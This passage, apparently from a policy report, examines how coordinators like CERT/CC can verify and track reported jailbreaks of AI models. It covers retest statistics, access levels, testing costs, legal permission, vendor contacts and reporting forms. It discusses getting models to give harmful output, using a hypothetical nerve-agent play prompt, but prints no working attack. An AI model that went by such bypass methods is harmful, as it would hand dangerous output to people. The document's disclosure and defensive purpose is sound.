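In the 10% case, she would expect about 14 successes before the fix and three after it. That is good evidence that the fix helped, but not that it eliminated the flaw. After three successes in 140 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the new success rate runs from about 0.7% to 6%, so an attacker who used a script to repeat the attempt could still succeed.

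If the old snapshot is still available, the coordinator can alternate between the two versions on the same days, so that server load or an unrelated infrastructure update affects both equally. Otherwise, she has to finish half of the trials before the vendor changes the model. But she also wants the vendor to act quickly, and can't reasonably ask it to leave a dangerous flaw in place for the sake of a better baseline. She could avoid this problem by running the first 140 trials before notifying the vendor, provided that they take hours, not weeks.

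All of this could still give the wrong answer if the analyst tests only the prompt in the report. Suppose the vendor of the nerve agent chatbot adds a filter that blocks the reporter's exact wording of the play but leaves the model unchanged. The results might look like this:

| Prompts tested | Successes before | Successes after |
|---|---|---|
| The reported wording, 140 trials | 14 | 0 |
| 70 other wordings, two trials each | 14 | 14 |

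An attacker who renames a character or rewrites the opening line would get the same results as before, even though the first row looks like an excellent fix. The vendor may still be acting in good faith, because blocking a known prompt is a sensible emergency measure while it works on a better fix. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* identifies the same danger for benchmarks, where developers can optimise against known test prompts without making their models more robust. It proposes telling developers how the failure works in general but withholding the test prompts. A coordinator has to give the vendor the reporter's prompt, so its retest should rely on the variations it withheld, which it also needs to have measured before the fix.

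The analyst should also repeat the test through every access route named in the report, since a filter on the chat website may not cover the API. Restoring an earlier model can also undo a fix. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o four days after its April 2025 update. If that update had fixed a jailbreak, the rollback could have brought it back. A coordinator that checks a fix in week two of an embargo should repeat at least a short test just before publishing the advisory, and include the date of that test.

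## Access, computing cost and permission to test

Checking a flaw and its fix can take thousands of conversations with the model. The vendor of a hosted model decides how many conversations an outside analyst can have, which versions she can use, how quickly she can send requests and whether she may test at all.

### What each level of access can confirm

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, classify access by how much of the system an auditor can see. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and look at outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights. "Outside-the-box" access provides information about the system, such as its documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

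A coordinator might get any of the following:

| Access | What the analyst can check | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public account | Whether the product produces the output, and roughly how often for that account | Whether the model or a filter refused |
| Programming interface with fixed settings | Success rates, many wordings, one snapshot against another | How the chat product behaves, with its own system prompt and filters |
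| Version without filters | Whether the weakness lies in the model | How often ordinary users would see the output |
| Internal logs | Whether the reported conversation took place, whether other users got the same output, what the vendor changed | Whether the vendor has shown her everything relevant |
| Weights | Exact reproduction, and the effect of a fix on the model itself | How a hosted product built on the model behaves |

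Casper and colleagues consider black-box access too weak for a rigorous audit, because an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and can't study the filters separately from the model. The first problem matters less to a coordinator. An auditor is searching for unknown flaws, whereas an analyst at CERT/CC starts with a prompt that supposedly works. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, and points out that its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. For the nerve agent prompt, the coordinator most needs to know that behavior. The objections matter more when the claim is broader, such as that the trick works in general or that a fix has removed the weakness.

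Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide up access differently in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They class switching off the filters, or using a version of the model without safety training, as black-box access. Either could save a coordinator a lot of work. In the earlier example of a filter that hid nine out of ten harmful answers, the analyst needed 99 trials with the filter and only 9 without it. Token probabilities could save even more. If the model's first word determines whether it complies, one request could show that the compliant word has a 1% chance, which would otherwise take hundreds of trials to estimate. But token probabilities can also help an outsider work out a model's size and architecture, which is one reason vendors restrict them.

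The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", so what counts as sufficient depends on the claim. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped to write the standard, asks for a snapshot close to the version the public will use and another without safety filters or safety training. It discloses which version it used for each test, and states publicly when its access was inadequate. CERT/CC could do the same in a vulnerability note with almost no extra work, for example by writing that its analysts used a public account and couldn't tell whether refusals came from the model or from a filter.

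Testing on the vendor's servers also lets the vendor see the prompts, which is a problem for a coordinator that wants to hold back some wordings to check a fix later. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The staff expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity evaluations and those by government bodies. Without such an arrangement, a coordinator should assume that the vendor could find the withheld wordings in its logs.

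### What a local copy settles

An open-weight model avoids most of these problems. The analyst controls the weights and settings, and can run as many trials as her hardware allows without showing anyone the prompts. If the jailbreak fails, she can rule out a change to the model as the cause.

A coordinator who tests a model locally learns nothing about a hosted product's filters, so she has to test each product separately before listing it in a note. But if she reproduces the flaw locally, she knows the weakness is in the model, so any company that hosts the model without good filters is probably exposed.

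The hardware can be a problem. Qwen3-235B, the model that Thinking Machines used in its Feynman test, has 235 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 470 gigabytes, so the analyst would need at least six processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Quantisation could reduce the model's size to about 120 gigabytes, but then she would be testing a slightly different model.

### What 9,440 conversations cost

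Suppose CERT/CC wants to know whether a trick, presenting a request as dialogue for a play, works on eight hosted products. An analyst writes 20 wordings and runs each one 59 times on each product. If a wording works 5% of the time on a product, 59 runs give her a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. That makes 20 × 59 × 8 = 9,440 conversations. If she sends six messages in each, the models must produce 56,640 replies.

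Vendors charge by the token, with separate prices for the text a model reads and the text it writes. Assume that each of her messages is 200 tokens long and each reply is 500, or about 375 words. The model reads the whole conversation again before every reply, so at turn *k* it reads 200*k* + 500(*k* − 1) tokens. Over six turns this adds up to 11,700 tokens of input, plus 3,000 tokens of output. If the prices per million tokens are *a* for input and *b* for output, one conversation costs

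(11,700*a* + 3,000*b*) / 1,000,000

The most capable public models from OpenAI and Anthropic both cost $8 for input and $40 for output, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists cheaper models, and OpenAI sells a small one, GPT-6 Luna, for $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output. The table shows what the whole test would cost if all eight products had the same rate. The last column adds 2,000 reasoning tokens to each reply, which vendors bill as output.

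| Example of a model at this rate | Input / output price | 9,440 conversations | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $2,016 | $6,548 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $1,008 | $3,274 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $504 | $1,637 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $25 | $82 |

The amount of reasoning is a guess, and it depends partly on a setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort, from "low" to "max". Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that can wait, so an analyst could save money by sending the first message of every conversation as one batch, then the second, and so on.

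Reading the results costs far more. If a person spends two minutes on each conversation, enough to read the last reply and skim the rest, grading takes about 315 hours, or eight working weeks. At an assumed $75 an hour for pay and overheads, grading would cost about $23,600, nearly 12 times the highest computing bill without reasoning. A second reader would double the cost of grading.

An automated grader would greatly reduce the reading time. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, grading all 9,440 conversations would cost roughly $94. Suppose the jailbreak works 5% of the time, and the grader catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would then flag about 600 conversations, which a person could read in 20 hours. That person would also need to check a sample of the unflagged conversations, and a hosted grader might not process the most dangerous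 outputs.

A coordinator rarely needs to start with the full test. Running only the reported wording 59 times on the reported product would cost about $13 at the top rate without reasoning, and the results would take two hours to read. That is not far above the cost of checking ordinary software. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) cites an automated system that reproduces known software flaws for $2.77 each. Most of the full test's cost comes from its 20 wordings and eight products. If the analyst only wants the trick's overall success rate, 100 wordings run twice on each product would take 1,600 conversations and cost about $340.

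### Whether money, staff or hardware runs out first

For an ordinary jailbreak, staff time is probably the tightest limit. A tester has to write the wordings, set up the test and check the grader. If the product is available only through a website, she may also have to type each message. At a minute per message, the 56,640 messages would take 944 hours, or about 24 weeks of full-time work. Even with a programming interface, if the jailbreak has to be adapted to each reply, she must either do that herself or use a second model to play the attacker.

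When the output could help someone build a weapon, specialists are the scarce resource. A chemist may need only a few hours to judge the nerve agent instructions, but a coordinator that mostly employs software analysts has to find a chemist first.

Cost matters most for rare flaws. Catching the assistant that leaks private data would take about 30,000 sessions for one prompt on one product, which would cost about $6,400 at the top rate and without reasoning. Testing 20 wordings on eight products to the same standard would cost more than $1 million.

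Testing AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, can be expensive because the analyst can't run them on real systems, so someone would have to build realistic imitations. The sessions themselves would still be affordable. Anthropic gives an example of a one-hour coding session that costs about $0.71, and at that price 9,440 sessions would cost about $6,700.

Hardware is the main limit on testing only for large open-weight models, and a coordinator can rent it. For hosted models, the main limit is how many requests a customer can send in a given time. Charnock and colleagues warn that such rate limits may prevent testers from getting statistically significant results. Anthropic sorts its customers into tiers with different limits and asks anyone who wants more than the top tier allows to contact its sales team. By asking for a higher limit, a coordinator might reveal its test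 before it was ready to notify the vendor.

### Permission to test

A jailbreak test involves bypassing safeguards or trying to obtain harmful output, which the terms of service for hosted models commonly forbid. Thousands of attempts by an analyst also look much like an attack. If the vendor suspends her account after 30 failed trials, she can conclude only that the success rate is probably below 10%. If the vendor applies stricter filters to her account without telling her, her remaining trials will measure how the product treats suspicious users.

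A safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules. It has several limits:

- It binds only the vendor that makes it, so a test of eight products might need eight separate promises.
- It may cover only the kinds of flaw that the vendor's disclosure programme accepts. A company that excludes jailbreaks from its programme may exclude them from the promise too.
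- It can't make a crime legal.

Transluce uses its disclosure policy to put some pressure on vendors. It may give no advance notice to a developer whose own disclosure policy lacks a safe harbour, or one that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. A coordinator would find this hard to copy, since its job is to get reports to vendors, including unhelpful ones.

Some evaluators would prefer legal protection to promises. Experts at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* called for it, but US states have not yet provided any for security researchers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviewed ten bills on advanced AI from seven states, and four of the bills are now law. The ten bills don't make researchers liable for anything, but they also contain no safe harbour for authorised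 security research that uses an advanced model.

Disclose.io is mainly concerned with people who use a model to test another system, but its argument also applies to a coordinator. The bills require large developers to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks, which gives those developers another reason to refuse requests that look like hacking. Most of the bills give them no reason to check whether the user has permission. Disclose.io presents this as an inference and notes that AI companies were refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills. Connecticut's law comes closest to solving the problem because its definition of a cyberattack covers only unauthorised access, but it still doesn't stop a developer from treating an authorised test as misuse.

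Some outputs, most clearly sexual images of children, are illegal to produce even with the vendor's permission. An analyst who tests whether an image generator makes them could commit a serious crime the first time a test succeeds. She can instead check the reporter's account for consistency, or test whether the same technique bypasses the filter for a lawful but prohibited subject. For direct evidence, she needs the vendor or a body with legal authority to handle the material. She may be able to obtain weapons instructions lawfully, but she then has to store them securely and limit who reads them.

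### Restricted-access programmes

Vendors now offer some models only to approved customers. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Rosalind, a life sciences model, under "Trusted Access" on its price list. OpenAI says customers need approval for its cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, and separate approval for a part of it called Daybreak Red.

A coordinator might well qualify for access to GPT-6 Cyber, which refuses fewer security questions than the public model and could help the coordinator's analysts with ordinary software bugs. It would be less useful for checking a jailbreak, because the public model might refuse a hacking question that GPT-6 Cyber answers. Approval to use GPT-6 Cyber also isn't permission to attack the public model's safeguards, so the coordinator should ask for that permission separately and in writing.

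### How much capacity coordinators have

Coordinators would have to fit this work around a growing number of reports about ordinary software. CISA, which sponsors CERT/CC, lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. In October 2026, the head of its vulnerability response work, Lindsey Cerkovnik, was preparing to leave after nearly six years (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). Her departure doesn't show that CISA will do less, but the agency will lose someone with long experience of tracking flaws.

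The number of entries in the CVE catalogue was surging when CISA published a plan in September to improve their quality. Experts complained that the plan didn't deal with software identifiers, which specify exactly what product an entry refers to (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). If identifying products is still an unresolved problem for ordinary software, it will be harder for hosted models, whose names often don't identify a fixed version.

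AI tools have made it easy to write bug reports that look convincing but are wrong. Agarwal describes two consequences. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed their bug bounty for good after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. In March 2026, HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in shared open-source software, because it had more submissions than it could triage.

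A single test can sometimes show whether a reported software flaw is real. In Agarwal's project, ten AI reviewers unanimously endorsed a nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL, a common encryption library, and one test of the real program showed they were wrong. A false report about a chatbot would take far longer to dismiss, because one failed attempt to reproduce a flaw is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

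If only one in 20 reports about AI models were true, a coordinator that ran the full test on every report would spend about $40,000 on models and 6,300 hours on grading by hand for each real flaw. Testing the reported wording 59 times first would cut this to about $250 and 39 hours. These savings strongly favor testing in stages, although the first stage would miss most flaws that appear less than 1% of the time.

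### Gold Eagle

The White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, on 14 July 2026 in response to the surge in reports. It uses AI to help combine findings from government and industry, decide which flaws are urgent and coordinate repairs. In August, CISA and the Treasury Department launched a tool for Gold Eagle that should identify duplicate reports and support validation, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026).

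Critics doubt that Gold Eagle will do as much as the government hopes. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) points out that the programme mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to fix anything. At the launch, the administration hadn't said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes. Hsiao (2026), in *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap*, reported that analysts also asked whether it would get flaws fixed or merely find more of them. Experts quoted by Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

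Gold Eagle's stated focus is software in open-source projects and critical infrastructure, so it probably won't test chatbots for jailbreaks. It could help indirectly if it removed enough duplicates to free analysts for other work, but it could also leave them with less time by sending them more software flaws to coordinate.

### Whether a CSIRT could borrow a government evaluator's access

Some government bodies already have the access that coordinators lack. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. It seems natural for CERT/CC to ask CAISI for help, and for Britain's national CSIRT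 to ask AISI.

Sharing the access would be difficult. Hurel and colleagues found that developers restrict access because they fear model theft, leaks and misuse, and they recommend limiting access by time and need to know. A vendor's agreement to let one team test one model before release does not cover another agency investigating complaints about it. Transluce warns that a non-disclosure agreement may prevent it from following its own disclosure policy, and a coordinator that couldn't publish what it learned would be much less useful.

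Even the institutes' access has limits. AISI had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues. A coordinator would have about 32 working days under a standard 45-day embargo, but the vendor needs much of that time to develop a fix. CAISI's remit is also narrower than a coordinator's. In 2025 the US government refocused it on national security, which would cover the nerve agent prompt but probably not a chatbot that encourages suicide.

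It would be more realistic for the institute, which already has access, to run the trials. The CSIRT could send it the prompts and the grading rule, and the institute would return the counts. The vendor would have to allow this in its agreement with the institute, and the CSIRT would have to trust the institute's work, but neither the CSIRT nor the institute would depend on the vendor's own test. Negotiating this during an embargo would take too long, so the CSIRT and the institute would need to settle it in advance.

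Several countries have the institutions to try this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Japan and the UK also helped CISA write its guide to disclosure programmes. So did the Netherlands, which belongs to the network only through the EU. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) introduces the network's guidance on automated testing. National CSIRTs in all these countries could adopt this guidance straight away because it requires no special access.

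In Europe, some access may come from law instead of negotiation. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), which supports the change, draft rules would specify that the Commission can obtain the weights, inspect the hosting infrastructure and have every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. That is more than a coordinator would need for most reports, but the power would belong to the Commission, so a national CSIRT would still have to ask for its help. Illinois will require large AI developers to commission independent audits from January 2028. The audits will check compliance with the state's law, and a published summary is unlikely to help an analyst decide whether a particular prompt works.

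## Finding someone to answer at the vendor

An outside evaluator can run trials for a coordinator, but only the vendor of a hosted model can check its logs and say what it has changed. If nobody at the vendor replies, the coordinator has to work without that evidence.

According to CERT/CC's *For Reporters*, the organisation tries to involve an unresponsive vendor in the case, but can publish a vulnerability note even if the vendor never responds. In such a note, CERT/CC could state that a jailbreak worked for its analysts on certain dates. It probably couldn't identify which internal version was at fault or explain why the jailbreak later stopped working.

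A report can go unanswered for several reasons:

- The vendor has no published way to report flaws.
- It has a reporting channel, but the rules exclude this kind of flaw.
- The report reaches a team that deals with something else.
- The right team gets the report and doesn't reply.

A reporter may not be able to tell these apart, and none of them is evidence that her report is wrong.

### How many vendors have no contact

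The best figures come from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, in which Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from product lists in nine AI categories published by Gartner, a market research firm, and counted each company once. For each vendor, they searched the main bug bounty platforms, the web and a collection of "security.txt" files, which companies place on their websites to tell people where to report flaws. They then checked the vendor's own site.

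| What the vendor offers | Share of the 264 vendors |
|---|---|
| A bug bounty, which pays for valid reports | 40% |
| A disclosure programme without payment | 16% |
| Only a contact address or similar channel | 8% |
| No reporting channel | 36% |

About a quarter of the 96 vendors in the last row had at least a web page about their security. The researchers may have missed some contacts, but they reasonably suggest that a reporter would have struggled to find those contacts too.

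Only 8% of model providers had no channel, well below the overall 36%, compared with 68% of companies selling platforms for data science and machine learning. OpenAI lists a bug bounty page, a disclosure policy and an email address in its security.txt file, so Dave Kuszmar's failure to reach the company about Time Bandit was not a case of a vendor having no address. The study also gives a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users the same weight as a specialist tool with a few hundred customers, so the share of users whose vendor has no channel is probably much lower than 36%.

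A coordinator is more likely to have trouble with a small company whose app runs on another company's model. Piao and colleagues left businesses that only put a chatbot on their website out of their sample, and they warn that their results may not apply to small vendors that use ready-made AI components. They recommend that app makers either forward reports to the model provider or say publicly which models they use. Without that information, a coordinator may not know whom else to ask. Even if the coordinator finds the model provider, the provider may not know the app's system prompt or control its filters.

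The study describes published policies up to August 2025. It doesn't cover the rules of private bounty programmes or test whether anyone answers messages sent to the addresses.

### Channels that exclude the flaw

Only 48 of the 264 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws or AI products in their policies. Piao and colleagues counted how often those policies accepted or excluded each type of flaw. These are some of the results:

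| Type of flaw | Mentions in scope | Mentions out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors were most willing to accept a flaw if it broke a familiar security rule, such as the rule that one customer can't read another's data. Most of these policies would cover the assistant that leaks data in one session out of 10,000, so its reporter should describe the leak before the prompt. Rewording the report wouldn't help with the nerve agent instructions, because that flaw exposes nobody's data. One reason Google gave for excluding jailbreaks was that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". The nerve agent instructions do appear only in the user's session, but they put other people at risk.

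Vendors gave several other reasons in their policies for excluding AI flaws. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven said the behaviour was what they expected from a model. Four considered the risk low, and two said they couldn't patch the problem. Five exclusions were based on a lack of reproducibility. Meta, for instance, excluded problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced".

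A coordinator may be able to address that last objection. If "consistently" means at a stable rate rather than on every attempt, 60 successes in 200 trials should satisfy the rule, provided a second analyst gets a similar result. Some vendors seem open to this argument. Of the nine that Piao and colleagues rated most supportive of AI reports, four made exceptions to their exclusions when a flaw was reproducible or came with a strong proof of concept, and five did so when harm was demonstrable. A vendor might therefore consider a report with trial counts even if it would reject one with only a single transcript.

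A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still act on a report about it. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, had no AI rules in its policy but patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Only seven vendors with a reporting channel rejected AI reports outright, and one of those, the bank Nubank, called its exclusion temporary. Policies also change quickly. At least 20 companies updated their policies on AI in 2024, and OpenAI has since the study begun paying for some prompt injection reports. A coordinator should read the current policy each time, even for a vendor it has dealt with before.

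The problems that policies exclude are often the ones the public hears about. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents involving vendors in the study, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. News coverage probably exaggerates the gap, since a chatbot's offensive answer is more newsworthy than a stolen model. Still, few disclosure programmes clearly accept reports of problems such as a chatbot that encourages suicide.

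A vendor that excludes AI problems from its bug bounty may mean only that it won't pay for reports of them. Eight vendors, including OpenAI and GitHub, excluded AI problems but offered another way to report them, such as a form or a separate email address. That is enough for a coordinator, which needs an answer rather than a reward. The exclusion also doesn't determine whether a flaw gets a CVE identifier. Some vendors can assign these identifiers for their own products, and CERT/CC prefers to let them. If such a vendor declines, CERT/CC can assign one itself, provided it considers the flaw eligible.

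### Reports that reach the wrong team

These extra routes make it easier to send a report to the wrong place. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. OpenAI has one form for harmful content and another for security flaws, and the same problem may fit both. Google's AI bounty programme defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three, and it sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere.

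The nerve agent report could go to a security team, a model safety team or a content moderation team. The security team might close it as out of scope without running the prompt. A content moderator might treat the conversation as a violation and suspend the reporter's account. The model safety team is the most likely to test the prompt on different versions of the model, but it may never see the report. Piao and colleagues suggest, as a deliberate simplification, that software engineers receive ordinary bug reports and data scientists receive AI ones. They leave the question of which departments actually receive them to future research.

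Coordinators risk mistaking an administrative decision for a technical one. If a team only checked the scope rules, its reply of "not a vulnerability" doesn't show whether the chatbot gives the instructions. The coordinator should ask who assessed the report, whether they ran the prompt, and on which version. If the first team can't answer, the coordinator can send the same report to the vendor's other addresses under one tracking number, so that the teams know they are handling one case.

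### When the right team doesn't reply

In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, Longpre complains that people either email flaws to a developer, "never to be seen again", or post them on social media to shame the developer. Reporters had trouble getting answers even before chatbots became popular. Piao and colleagues recall that when Boucher and Anderson told several companies that an invisible change to a text's encoding could fool their language software, they got little response, and most of the companies didn't fix the problem at the time. Some large vendors didn't respond even to a coordinator, when CERT/CC contacted them about the jailbreaks in its 2025 note.

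It may be hard to tell whether a vendor is slow to respond or will never respond. Among the policies that mentioned AI, 65% gave a timetable for responding, compared with 31% of the others. But the timetables varied from "as soon as possible" to "within 90 days", which is twice CERT/CC's usual 45-day embargo. A vendor could meet a 90-day deadline and still respond six weeks after the advisory came out.

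The vendor may delete the relevant logs while the coordinator waits for an answer, so the coordinator's first message should include the conversation link or request identifier and ask the vendor to keep the matching records. The vendor can do that in a few minutes, before it has decided whether the flaw is real. An answer that arrives after the coordinator has closed the case may still be useful. CERT/CC lists a change in the vendor's cooperation as a reason to ask CERT/CC to reconsider a closed report.

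### Models that nobody answers for

The study of 264 vendors covered companies, but individuals can publish AI models too. A student might fine-tune an open-weight model (train it further on her own data), upload it to a hosting site such as Hugging Face, and never log in again. Thousands of people could still download it. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to address flaws that spread through fine-tuning, so a coordinator has little guidance on who counts as the vendor.

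The lack of a vendor contact does little to stop an analyst from confirming a flaw in an abandoned open-weight model, because she can test her own copy. But there may be nobody willing to fix the flaw.

She can look for someone by testing the original model that the student's version was derived from. Suppose a jailbreak works in 60 of 200 trials on the student's model. If it works about as often on the original, the weakness probably came from there, so the original's developer is the right vendor to contact, and other models derived from the original are worth checking. If the jailbreak almost never works on the original, the fine-tuning probably weakened the safeguards. The developer can then fairly say that the flaw isn't in its model, although it might want to know how easily fine-tuning weakened its safeguards.

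Some people remove a model's safeguards on purpose. If the student advertises that her model never refuses a request, a dangerous answer doesn't break her own policy, and the coordinator may struggle to call it a flaw. The answer, or the model itself, might still break the hosting site's rules or the original model's licence. In that case, the coordinator would be asking someone to remove the model rather than repair it.

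Vendors also shut down. Two of the vendors without a channel in the study by Piao and colleagues may have done so, since the researchers couldn't open their websites. When a company closes a hosted chatbot, the flaw normally disappears too. But if the company had released the model's weights, other firms may still run the model in their own products. Each of those firms is the vendor for its own service and can add a filter, even if it lacks the skills or data to retrain the model.

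When there is no such firm and the uploader doesn't answer, the hosting site is probably the best remaining contact. It may be able to add a warning or take the model down, though it can't recall copies already downloaded. An advisory can help people who have those copies by including the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents that identifies an exact copy even if it has been renamed. A quantised copy would have a different hash, so the advisory should also name the original model and describe how to test for the flaw.

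### One form for many recipients

A flaw that affects several vendors multiplies these problems, because someone has to find the right contact at each one. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a responsible researcher might want to notify a dozen organisations, and that filling in all their forms could take a day or more. They were announcing FLARE-AI, a website that turns one form into a report for many recipients.

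*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposed a standard flaw report that would identify the system, describe the flaw, explain how to reproduce it and name the policy it breaks. If the flaw lay in a model's output, the reporter would also state how often the output appeared. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would then pass the report to everyone who might need to act, including developers and the sites that host models. Longpre and Appel, two of the paper's 34 authors, summarise the proposal in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They add that a plain company email address isn't enough, because reporters need a way to stay anonymous and to remain in touch while the vendor reproduces and fixes the flaw.

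FLARE-AI's developers compared 12 existing forms, which had between 7 and 53 fields. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Longpre and colleagues write that people who report flaws wanted a short form, while recipients wanted more detail. FLARE-AI requires six fields but offers up to 30.

The form's first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions follow. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the site does not accept the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, since even sending the evidence could be a crime. Otherwise, the site produces a file that other organisations' software can read and suggests recipients based on the systems named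 in the report. The reporter chooses among these recipients, which include CERT/CC, through VINCE.

FLARE-AI delivers reports but doesn't check whether they are true. CERT/CC or another recipient has to do that with whatever the reporter supplied. Reporters can include statistical evidence and a session identifier, which could help a vendor find the conversation in its logs, but both are optional. In their sample report, Longpre and colleagues describe extracting part of a model's weights. They give the version as "GPT-3.5-Turbo", with no snapshot date, and the prevalence as "uncommon". It is only an illustration, but an analyst who received a jailbreak report like that wouldn't know whether to plan 20 trials or 2,000.

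FLARE-AI is also very new. According to Zhu and colleagues, it was still a demonstration when it launched on 1 July 2026, and delivered reports to only a few organisations. Its developers don't appear to have published any adoption figures since then. Longpre and colleagues list its effects on reporting rates and triage speed as questions for future research.

The route to the US coordinators is changing too. On 17 September 2026, CISA moved its own intake of reports to VINCE-NT, a new platform that it runs itself (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*). *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026) describes VINCE-NT as a replacement for the original VINCE, which CERT/CC hosts. It is unclear whether FLARE-AI's reports will go to the new platform, the old one or both.

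If FLARE-AI becomes popular, it could make some of the coordinator's work harder. Security researchers who tried it warned that reports with only slightly different prompts could flood the system. Sending a report to every vendor at once would also let them all change their models before an analyst had measured how often the jailbreak worked. A reporter who expects CERT/CC to test the flaw could avoid this by reporting it there first, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

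Anonymous reports are also hard to follow up. FLARE-AI makes contact details optional, which protects people who fear retaliation. But CERT/CC lets only people with a VINCE account take part in a case, and it uses the email address on an earlier report to link that report to a new account. If the reporter leaves no address, the analyst has no obvious way to ask how many attempts failed or whether the chatbot's memory was on. As a compromise, CERT/CC suggests opening an account with a pseudonym and a disposable email address.

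## Whether a coordinator should rely on the vendor's own checks

Suppose the coordinator reaches the right team, and the vendor of the nerve agent chatbot replies that it couldn't reproduce the behaviour. The vendor may be right, but it may also have run the prompt only three times or tested a version that already had a new filter. The coordinator then has to decide whether to close the case, run its own trials or publish an advisory that the vendor disputes.

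### What neutrality requires

A reporter who expects a vendor to treat her badly can ask a coordinator to act as a neutral party, according to CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. A neutral coordinator must hold the reporter and the vendor to the same standard of evidence and have no stake in the result.

An analyst who requires a transcript and a model name from a reporter should require similar detail from a vendor that says it can't reproduce the flaw. In practice, a denial needs more detail than a report, because one genuine transcript shows that the behaviour occurred, while a failure to reproduce it means little unless the vendor says how many trials it ran. CERT/CC advises that a description or a screenshot can be enough to validate a report in easy cases, while complex ones may need stronger evidence. Coordinators could apply the same scale to vendors,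 readily accepting "we don't sell a product by that name" but asking for stronger evidence of "our filters block this".

CERT/CC also has a "presume benevolence" principle, which is to assume that anyone who takes the trouble to report a flaw probably wants to reduce harm. A report made with good motives can still be wrong. A coordinator can also assume good motives in vendors, since many mistaken denials probably come from testing too little or testing the wrong version.

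It is harder for a coordinator to have no stake in the outcome. The Shostack + Friends Blog (2014) doubted that any party was truly neutral while governments were spending heavily on cyberwar, and pointed out that large companies with an interest in the outcome manage some disclosures. CERT/CC doesn't sell a chatbot, but a US government agency sponsors it, and it needs the same vendors to cooperate in the next case. A coordinator can't remove such ties, but it can disclose them and publish its evidence so that readers don't have to take its neutrality on trust.

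### Reasons to rely on the vendor

The argument for accepting the vendor's findings has three premises:

- Only the vendor has the logs, the weights and a record of every version.
- Coordinators often accept vendors' findings about ordinary software.
- Independent testing is slow and expensive.

Only the vendor of a hosted model can see its logs and weights, but that access matters only for some questions. For example, a coordinator needs the vendor to say which filter it added on a particular day, but anyone with an account can check whether the chatbot answers the reported prompt.

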